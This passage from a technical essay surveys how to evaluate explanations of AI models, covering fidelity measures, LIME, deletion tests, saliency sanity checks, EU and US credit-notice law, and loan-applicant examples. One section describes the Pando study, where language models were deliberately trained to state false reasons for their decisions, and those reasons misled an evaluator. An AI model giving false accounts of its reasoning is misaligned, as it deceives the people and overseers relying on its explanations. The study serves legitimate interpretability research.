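Wrongly naming a feature as important and leaving out an important one also do different kinds of harm, which is the better argument for treating these faults separately. A single heading suits a catalogue of measures, where many entries would otherwise appear twice, but someone deciding what an explanation must do needs to know which fault to avoid first. Subhash and colleagues offer a workable compromise by keeping the single word "fidelity" but distinguishing false positives (features wrongly named as important) from false negatives (important features left out).

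### Where the measures are concentrated

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues sort more than 400 measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity, and three more partly measure it. Twelve measure plausibility, about six each measure continuity and parsimony, two each measure coverage and consistency, and one measures efficiency. A property with few groups is not necessarily neglected, since efficiency, for example, can be measured simply by timing.

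The distribution across formats is just as uneven. The right-hand column adds measures that Dembinsky and colleagues think would transfer to a format, though they found no report of anyone trying them there.

| Format | Groups in reported use | Groups including likely transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples | 15 | 25 |
| White-box surrogates | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
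| Natural language | 2 | 17 |

Half of the groups each come from five publications or fewer, and eight of them from just one. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with an expected answer and combines two different kinds of test. In some, researchers build a dataset so that they know what the model must be relying on. In others, people mark what they think the model should have relied on, so the test measures plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the water and score badly against a person's outline of the boat.

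Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 58% used a quantitative measure, and 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Overall, coherence and output-completeness were measured most often, ahead of correctness. Fidelity has the greatest variety of measures, but researchers introducing new methods have often checked whether their explanations looked right instead.

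Few measures come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several complementary measures and comparing the results with those of random or naive explanations.

### A procedure for choosing

Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to identify their explanation format first, because it determines which measures they can use, and then to pick the properties most relevant to their goals. They recommend that practitioners who are in doubt put fidelity first for trustworthiness, and they regard parsimony as the main practical concern. This advice is sensible if the format is already fixed, but otherwise starting with the format favours feature attributions, which have the most measures, even where a rule would serve the reader better.

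Markus and colleagues start from the reason for wanting an explanation. They distinguish checking that a model meets some other requirement, such as fairness, from justifying decisions to other people and from discovering something new. They also point out that explanations cost time and money, and may not be worth it for a model that has little impact or has already proved itself. Where an explanation is worth having, the choice of properties can proceed in three steps:

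1. Name the user and the decision that they will make with the explanation.
2. Name the error in the explanation that would do the most harm to that decision.
3. Rank the properties, starting with the one that prevents that error.

The ranking should lead to minimum standards rather than weights in an average. Some researchers combine scores into a single number, though Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus on how. In an average, a high score on one property can hide a serious fault in another. If fidelity and parsimony both run from 0 to 1, a one-line explanation that scores 0.5 for fidelity and 1.0 for parsimony has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on both. A lender that requires fidelity of at least 0.7 would reject the first.

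### The loan applicant

Subhash and colleagues use a loan applicant to show when false positives matter most. An applicant will act on the reasons in the letter, so acting on them should change the outcome. If Ana's letter wrongly mentions a missed payment, she may spend weeks disputing a record that never counted against her. An omission could be harmless by comparison, because if the letter mentions only her debt, she can pay it down and get the loan without learning that her employment also mattered.

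For an applicant who wants to reapply, the most important property is therefore fidelity, in the sense of giving no false reasons, followed by parsimony, stability and completeness. Stability matters because Ana may need six months to repay the debt, and the advice won't help her if the lender retrains the model in that time and the new version doesn't use debt.

Ben's case shows that "no false reasons" is not quite the right requirement. A letter that tells him "you missed a payment" is true, and the missed payment was enough for refusal. But if he clears it and reapplies, the lender will decline him again for his debt and short employment. The letter is bad advice because it leaves out what else he must change. Ben needs one of his contrastive explanations, such as the missed payment together with the debt, rather than a sufficient reason.

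Omissions become more serious when an applicant also wants to contest the decision. Suppose Ana has been in her job for three years but the lender's file shows ten months. A letter that mentions only debt gives her no reason to check her employment record, so she never finds the mistake. For this purpose, completeness about which data the lender used rises to second place.

### What EU law requires

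European data protection law is mainly concerned with contesting decisions. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that phrase means.

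The explanation CK received was parsimonious and clear, but this was of no use to her without fidelity. The company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score suggested very good credit, but the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian court saw clear indications that the information was false.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The word "actually" requires fidelity, and "concise" requires parsimony. If CK's score differed from the real assessment, the company must explain the difference too.

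The Court had to decide whether people can demand an exhaustive explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the information. The Court required all relevant information but did not adopt the word "exhaustive". It ruled that merely handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be concise and intelligible enough. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

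Under the judgment, a national court may find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds "and how they have been used". These requirements suggest that a letter telling Ana only that lower debt would have changed the decision is probably not enough. The lender could fix this by adding a sentence that names payment history, debt and length of employment as the data it considered. A three-line scorecard would probably also be acceptable, because the Court objected to complexity, not to numbers.

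The Court set no standard for stability. A lender could meet every requirement in the judgment and still give two nearly identical applicants quite different reasons, as long as both sets of reasons were true.

### The scientist

Subhash and colleagues contrast the applicant with a scientist who studies a model that accurately predicts how proteins interact. The scientist wants to know which features are worth investigating. They can use their knowledge of the field to rule out a wrongly named feature, losing only some time, but they may miss a discovery if the explanation leaves a feature out. Scientists may also be willing to spend much longer reading an explanation than an applicant would.

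Suppose the model relies on 10 of 200 protein features. One explanation names five features, all of them correct. Another names 40, including all 10 that matter. If each feature takes a day to check, the longer list takes 35 more days and leads to five more findings, which many scientists would accept. If each check takes a month in the laboratory, the five extra findings take almost three more years, and the shorter list may be the better place to start. For an applicant, a list in which three out of four reasons are false would be useless.

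A scientist who can spend a day on each check needs completeness most and parsimony least. Stability matters more to the scientist than to the applicant, but in the sense that explanations should agree across equally accurate models. When features are correlated, such models can rely on different ones, as the additive models of reoffending did with race. Dembinsky and colleagues have good reason not to require this agreement when the aim is to explain one particular model. But the scientist wants to learn about proteins, and a feature that matters in only one of several equally accurate models is weaker evidence about proteins than a feature that matters in all the models.

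Plausibility should carry little weight here. Experts can quickly weed out false positives using their knowledge of the field, but any features that would be new to the field would also look wrong to them. Experiments are a safer way to rule out false positives.

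## Checking fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

When the lender gives an auditor the complete decision tree, the auditor doesn't need to measure its fidelity, because the explanation is the model. The auditor only has to confirm that the lender's software runs this tree. This check matters because the score that Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave CK did not match the assessment behind her refusal.

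A summary of a model can differ from the model, even when the model is interpretable. Suppose the lender's software adds 1.4 for a missed payment and 0.6 each for high debt and short employment, and declines at 1.2 or more. This gives the same decisions as the tree. A leaflet that rounds every number to the nearest whole one would give each warning sign one point and set the threshold at one. Under the leaflet's rule, applicants with only high debt or only short employment would be declined, but the software approves them. The leaflet and the software agree on only six of the eight possible combinations of warning signs. The top levels of a deep tree, a ranking of features by importance and a sentence describing a curve are also summaries, and they need checking too.

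### How often a surrogate agrees with the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so the simplest check is to count how often they match the model's. For a surrogate g, a model f and n inputs,

fidelity(g, f) = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals one if the two predictions agree and zero otherwise. The outsider's missed-payment rule agrees with the tree on seven of the eight possible applicants, which is 87.5%.

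Fidelity depends on which inputs the analyst counts. If only one real applicant in 50 resembles Ana, the same rule has a fidelity of 98% among real applicants but is still wrong about every applicant like her. High fidelity can also be uninformative. If a lender declines 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the lender 95% of the time. An analyst should therefore compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of always predicting the most common decision, and report fidelity separately for declined applicants.

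An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without giving the model's actual reasons. Suppose the lender's files also record late fees, which the tree ignores, and everyone with a missed payment has paid one. The rule "decline if there is a late fee" then agrees with the tree exactly as often as the missed-payment rule does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object to agreement scores mainly because explanations with similar scores can give inconsistent accounts of the same model. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites supporting experiments by Guidotti. As the number of features grew, rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules, and attribution methods missed relevant features or weighted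 them incorrectly.

### The local version

LIME applies the idea of agreement to the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over altered copies z of the input. For a text, LIME makes these copies by deleting random words, and z′ records which words remain. The squared term is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any surrogate that uses more than K words. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes nearby copies count more, where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

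The choice of σ can change the explanation, even though the surrogate counts as "local" either way. If D counts changed features and σ is 1, a copy with one change has a weight of 0.37 and a copy with two changes has a weight of 0.02, so the surrogate mostly has to fit the closest copies. If σ is 2, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, and the surrogate has to fit a much wider area.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that even the best g can be unfaithful, for two reasons. The surrogate's features may be unable to express what the model uses, as when a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" and the explanation can only point to patches of the image. The model may also be so nonlinear near x that no linear surrogate fits it well. They suggest showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation, which is good advice because users can't tell from a list of weights whether the fit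 is close or poor.

They also note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, while global fidelity would imply local fidelity. The second claim holds only if global fidelity is perfect. For example, the missed-payment rule agrees with the tree almost everywhere but disagrees with it on Ana's case.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares its prediction test for written explanations to LIME's objective, with the reader of the explanation replacing the surrogate model.

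### Changing the input to test a list of reasons

Attributions and rationales make no predictions to compare directly with the model's, so researchers test their fidelity by changing the input and recording how the model responds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses three common measures of this kind. Let s(x) be the model's score for the outcome being explained, such as the probability of refusal.

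**Infidelity** applies to attributions. For an attribution φ and a random change I to the input,

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Here φ·I is the change in the score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower is better.

**Sufficiency** and **comprehensiveness** apply to a rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

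If the features in R are enough for the prediction, keeping only them should barely lower the model's score, so a low sufficiency value is good, despite the name. If the prediction depends on them, removing them should lower the model's score a lot, so a high comprehensiveness value is good.

To "remove" a feature from Ana's file, the lender has to replace it with something. Suppose it replaces each removed feature with a random yes or no, with equal probability. Ana's refusal is certain, so s(x) = 1. If the lender keeps her high debt and short employment and removes her payment record, she is refused either way, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0. If the lender removes debt and employment instead, she is refused only if both are replaced with "yes". The probability of that is 1/4, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The table adds two worse rationales.

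| Rationale for Ana | Refusal probability, only these kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Refusal probability, these removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and S | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| M and D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| M, D and S | 1 | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Ana's true sufficient reason scores best. A sufficiency of zero here means that the kept features guarantee refusal, because the random values cover every possibility. The third rationale also guarantees refusal, but it includes her payment record, which played no part, so comprehensiveness drops from 3/4 to 3/8. That drop depends on how removed features are replaced. Resetting them to "no" leaves the false reason undetected, as it did with Ana's three-reason letter.

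Comprehensiveness fails in a different way for Ben, who has all three warning signs. His missed payment alone is enough for refusal, so the rationale {missed payment} has a sufficiency of 0. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, because his debt and employment still lead to refusal without the missed payment. The same is true of the rationale {debt, employment}. Whenever a model has two independent grounds for a decision, removing one doesn't change the decision, so a correct reason gets the lowest possible comprehensiveness score for a prediction like Ben's.

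Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. Suppose Ana's attribution gives debt and employment 1/2 each, and the tester resets debt, employment or both to "no", with equal probability. Resetting either one lowers the score by 1, not the predicted 1/2, and resetting both lowers it by the predicted 1. The infidelity, which is the average squared error, is therefore 1/6. An attribution of 1 each predicts the single changes correctly but predicts a fall of 2 when both are reset, so its infidelity is 1/3. The best available attribution, 2/3 each, has an infidelity of 1/9. No pair of numbers can reach zero, because the effect of the two changes together is not the sum of their separate effects. If the tester had tried only single changes, the attribution of 1 each would have had an infidelity of zero.

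### Deletion curves and unnatural inputs

Deletion tests extend comprehensiveness to a whole ranking of features. The tester removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests use only the model's scores, so they don't require a known correct explanation.

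With the same random replacements as before, removing Ana's debt, then her employment, then her payment record changes the refusal probability from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8. Removing her payment record first, then debt, then employment leaves it at 1, then lowers it to 3/4 and 5/8. Averaged over all four values, including the starting 1, the first order scores lower, as it should, at 0.59 against 0.84. The first curve rises at the end because Ana's real payment record is clean, and replacing it with a random one makes refusal more likely. "Removing" a feature is therefore not neutral.

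*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that both curves depend on the replacement value. For images, testers use black pixels, blur, average colours or random noise. The harder problem is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model has processed. If the score falls when a tester blacks out a dog's head, the head may have mattered, or the black square itself may have lowered the score. Similarly, in tabular data, replacing a pensioner's age with 30 produces an unrealistic record of a 30-year-old drawing a pension.

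*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a trade-off in image models that every replacement value seems to involve. The values that removed information most effectively also pushed the images away from normal inputs fastest. Insertion tests start from such an abnormal image, so they favour whichever attribution brings the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, which is not quite the same as finding the pixels behind the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised heatmaps directly for the insertion curve, then examined the network's internal computation. It reports that even black inputs with no content can induce high confidence.

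On tabular data, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced features with random draws from a normal distribution. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, and another method, MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than a random ranking. The paper treats this as a failed sanity check for both methods. The result may also reflect a flaw in the test, since independent random draws ignore correlations between features in real data.

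One answer is to make the altered inputs familiar to the model. Madsen and colleagues count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of the changes within a set tolerance (agreement) and the model was trained to handle inputs with such changes (validity). This works for someone building a new model but not for an auditor who receives a finished one. A procedure called ROAR also avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model without the features, but the retrained model is not the one that made the decision.

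The problem is milder for a small interpretable model. The lender's tree gives a definite answer for any combination of yes and no, including combinations that no applicant has. That answer is a fact about the tree, but it may not be relevant to Ana.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, the model scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The score also depends on how features combine. It is only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone, 7 with features 2 and 3 alone, and 6 with features 3 and 4 alone. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

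| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The first attribution gives every single-feature effect exactly, but it comes last on the other two measures because features 1 and 2 add little to the score without the others. The disagreement doesn't come from an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

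A constructed example shows only that reversals are possible. But Shanklin and colleagues also cite tests by Tomsett and colleagues, who borrowed reliability checks from psychology and found that measures for image heatmaps do not measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes conclusions about faithfulness as varying across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

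According to Shanklin and colleagues, every measure of this kind contains three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester tries;
- the assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how the tester combines the results into one number.

The last of these changes what the test detects. Faithfulness correlation measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the score. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the correlation, but it makes the infidelity much worse.

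Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in these terms. The measures fall into three groups, according to what a reader takes the explanation to mean.

| What the reader takes from the explanation | Test | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers predict how the score will change | Compare predicted with actual changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The prediction depends on the named features | Change the named features and see whether the score moves | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve (a deletion test), prediction gap on important features |
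| The named features are enough | Keep the named features, change the rest and see whether the score holds | Sufficiency, insertion curves, prediction gap on unimportant features |

They argue that the disagreement comes mostly from these different readings rather than from errors in measuring a single quantity. "High debt, short employment" could mean that Ana's refusal depended on these two features, or that the two were enough for it. The list does not show which, so the right measure depends on how the reader will use the list.

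This is persuasive, and it explains why years of new measures have not produced a winner. But some disagreements are measurement errors. Two testers who want to know the same thing about an image can get different answers because one used black pixels and the other used blur. All eight measures also use only the model's outputs, so the lender's tree and scorecard would get identical results on every one. None can therefore show that the software checked Ana's payment history first.

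### Adverse action notices

In US lending, the law settles some of these choices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal in an adverse action notice. This requirement dates from 1976, and Regulation B implements it. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids creditors to leave out any principal reason. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the statute and the official interpretation still stand.

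The notices have two purposes. Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct an error. A false but innocent-sounding reason would defeat both purposes.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It works in four steps:

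1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The method, Baseline Shapley, switches factors from the reference value to the applicant's value one by one, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders.
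4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference profile can change the reasons a notice gives. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for payment history and 5 for savings. If applicants who only just qualify average 20 and 18, the shortfalls are 10 and 13, so savings is the main reason. Against a very strong applicant with 40 and 20, the shortfalls are 30 and 15, so payment history is the main reason. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature, although their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the applicant did not qualify rather than why they fall short of an ideal customer. One of the official interpretation's two example methods compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

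The law is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the applicant's credit use was recorded incorrectly, the notice gives them no reason to check it.

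Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. For Ben, no single change alters the decision, so that ranking gives all three of his warning signs a score of zero. Baseline Shapley, measured against an applicant with no warning signs, at least gives a usable answer, with 2/3 for his missed payment and 1/6 for each of the other two signs.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by treating an interacting pair as one reason, such as "short credit history combined with high use of credit". In their example, this combined reason would rank first, with an effect of 4. Creditors need not describe how a factor counted against someone, but the passages that Shanklin and colleagues cite do not prohibit it.

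### Known-answer tests with synthetic data

In a known-answer test, unlike the measures so far, researchers set up a case where they already know the right explanation. In the simplest design, they generate data from a rule, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation names the features in the rule.

This design has a weakness, which is that the model may not have learned the rule. Suppose researchers generate refusals from missed payments, but the data also contains the late fees that always accompany them. The model may learn to use the fees instead. A faithful explanation would then name late fees and score zero. When the explanation and the answer key differ, nobody can tell whether to blame the explanation or the model, the problem that gives *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) its title.

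Answer keys drawn by people have the same fault, as in the earlier example of the boat and the water. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, objects that such keys ignore the model altogether. In a text example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone marking the relevant words by hand would have chosen others, so the correct explanation would have been scored as wrong. *Position* (2024) adds that a decision may have several equally valid explanations, as Ben's does, while an answer key usually contains one.

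Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti avoid the blame problem by taking the answer key from the trained model's behaviour. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts such as wings and beaks. Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird again without wings and leave no hole in the picture. The true importance of part j is then

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

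If the model has learned to recognise a species by its beak when its designers intended it to use the wings, the key will credit the beak. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used explanation methods and found significant limitations in them.

Their answer key is faithful to the model, but it uses one of the readings that Shanklin and colleagues distinguish, the effect of removing one component at a time. It gives debt and employment 1 each for Ana. It gives every feature zero for Ben, so an explanation that correctly named his missed payment would lose marks. A poor result on such a test therefore counts most strongly against a method when the model's components act separately.

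### Interpretable models as the answer key

Researchers can also run a post-hoc method on an interpretable model and compare the explanation with the model's visible logic. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) trained a shallow decision tree and treated the features on each path as the true reasons. It counted how many of these features appeared in the top half of each method's ranking. LIME and the paper's own method both recovered a high share.

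This test is lenient because a method can place several irrelevant features in the top half without penalty. The answer key is also wrong for some cases. For example, Ana's path includes her payment record, so a method that correctly left it out would lose a mark.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses logistic regression and naive Bayes instead. In both, the log-odds are a sum of one term per feature, so each feature's contribution is exact and the key contains no redundant conditions. But *The Blame Problem* notes that the scores are highly sensitive to how the tester measures the similarity between the explanation and the key, and that the methods under test were meant for black boxes, not for models this simple. Failure on logistic regression is a reason to suspect a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a neural network with strong interactions.

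The same approach can test the fidelity measures themselves. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of simple shapes, one with plain black backgrounds and one with textured ones. They read an explanation of each prediction off the tree and scored it with four fidelity measures, including infidelity. These explanations were perfect and should have received perfect scores, but no measure gave one, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that current measures are too unreliable for real use.

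The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The "perfect" explanation marked every pixel on the tree's path as important and weighted it by impurity, a statistic that tree learners use to choose questions during training. Izza and colleagues showed that many paths contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction. A training statistic is also a poor measure of how much one pixel mattered for one image, so some of the explanation's low scores may have been correct. The experiment does show that reading the path is not interchangeable with applying the usual fidelity measures.

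### Randomising the model

Some explanation methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a simple test for this, which replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. For a linear model, a gradient-based explanation is just the weights, so it changes automatically. For a deep network, the tester can randomise the layers cumulatively or one at a time. A companion test trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares the two models' explanations.

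The lender could do this with the scorecard by swapping the point values of missed payments and high debt. High debt alone would then be enough for refusal. If a letter-writing program still gives Ana the same reasons in the same order, it is not getting them from the scorecard.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters, although both methods had performed very well on other measures. In a more recent use of the test, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations of −0.24 to 0.28 between the original and new heatmaps after randomising an image network from the top down, but correlations as high as 0.92 after randomising single layers. A high correlation after randomising a single layer could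 mean either that the explanation is insensitive or that the layer doesn't matter much.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the finding that guided backpropagation fails the original test. It placed two objects in each image and trained one model to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each model and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. The original test's outcome therefore depends partly on the images and the task. If an image contains a single object on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object.

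*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several methods that can still produce plausible explanations of random networks, including attribution, sparse autoencoders (which split a network's activity into simpler features) and even causal analyses. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative. A random network is a natural alternative to start with. Passing that test is only a minimum requirement, because a program that used the model's weights to generate meaningless numbers would always pass.

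### Language models trained on hidden decision trees

The largest known-answer test with language models is *Pando* (2026), by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following secret decision trees. Each input had ten named fields, and each tree used between one and four of them. They kept only the models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation cases.

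One group of models learned to give its real reasons after each decision, a second learned to give false reasons that mentioned none of the fields it actually used, and a third received no training in explanation. A separate language model then saw ten decisions from each model, plus the output of one explanation method, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of those cases in which the prediction matched the original model's decision.

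| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Trained to give real reasons | Trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
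| None, but assuming that the rule is a tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Truthful reasons helped more than any tool for examining the model's internals, and false reasons were worse than none. Among the internal tools, only the two based on gradients gave a consistent gain. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Whether a field was part of the secret rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but no more than about 2% for the tools not based on gradients. Scores from those tools mostly reflected which field was being scored, not whether the decision depended on it.

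The last row shows that a simple program did almost as well as relevance patching without looking at the model's internals. It assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fit the ten examples. Accuracy depended more on the difficulty of the rule than on the tool. With relevance patching, it fell from 96.6% for trees of depth one to 60.8% for trees of depth four. Part of that fall comes from thresholds, because an explanation can identify the right field without revealing the cut-off, and a tree of depth four has 15 questions.

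*Pando* handles the blame problem well. Its main score compares predictions with the model's actual decisions, so it remains fair even if a model learned a slightly different rule. Only a secondary score, which checks whether the inferred rule mentions the right fields, relies on the planted tree. On the secondary score, relevance patching reached 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. However, the models were small, researchers had planted their rules, and the score also depends on how well another language model could use each tool's output.

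### Checking a text claim by claim

The lender could check a written explanation by resubmitting Ana's file with changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. Its system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and works out what each one implies about the model. It then tests those implications by editing the input and running the model. If a draft claims that iron was the reason for crafting a pickaxe in a video game, FAX removes the iron. If the model still crafts the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

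Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three game-playing models with different goals. An evaluator read each explanation and predicted what the model would do in edited situations. With FAX, 46% of these predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 18% when the language model reflected on its own draft without running any tests. All the systems that used a language model to write the text scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency did not indicate fidelity.

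The 46% is not the share of true statements, because the evaluator chose different situations for each explanation and some were harder than others. Kim and colleagues also warn about easy benchmarks. On familiar tables such as loan data, an evaluator can often guess the decision from general knowledge. Most people would expect a missed payment to count against an applicant, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Researchers can address this by measuring how well the evaluator does without the explanation, or by using a model with unusual preferences.

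### The order in which to run the checks

Quick checks that can rule out an explanation should come first, because a detailed score is useless if the explanation does not depend on the model.

1. **Compare the explanation with the model in use.** If the explanation is the whole model, run past cases through the published version and the software. If every result matches, and the software contains the published model, no further check of fidelity is necessary.
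2. **Write down what the reader will take the explanation to mean.** For a rationale, decide whether the named features are supposed to be enough for the outcome, or whether changing them is supposed to reverse it.
3. **Randomise the model.** Reject any method whose explanations stay the same, after making sure that the test cases contain more than one thing to highlight.
4. **Run the method on a model with a known answer.** Choose one with interactions like those in the real model, and include a case like Ben's, with two independent grounds for the same decision.
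5. **Test the real model with the measure that fits step 2.** Use replacement values that could occur in a real case, repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, and compare the score with that of a random explanation.
6. **Break the result down.** For a surrogate, check its agreement with the model on the case in question, on the less common outcome and on each group of people, as well as overall.

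Checking a single letter can take little work. If the lender tells Ana that either lower debt or longer employment would have got her approved, two runs of the software, one with each change, are enough to check the claim.

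## Checking completeness: what does the explanation leave out?

An explanation can contain only true statements and still mislead people by what it omits, as Ben's letter did by mentioning only his missed payment. Each meaning of "completeness" rules out a different kind of omission and needs its own test.

| What should be complete | Test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the model's workings | Compare the explanation with a list of the model's parts | It may be far too long to read |
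| The information needed to recover the output | Work out the prediction from the explanation | The same prediction may have a second, unstated reason |
| The sum of the contributions | Add them up and compare the total with the change in output | The contributions may belong to the wrong features |
| The set of concepts | Predict from the concepts alone | A concept that matters only in rare cases may be missing |
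| The range of cases | Count the cases that get an explanation | The cases left out may be the ones people ask about |

### Describing all of the model's workings

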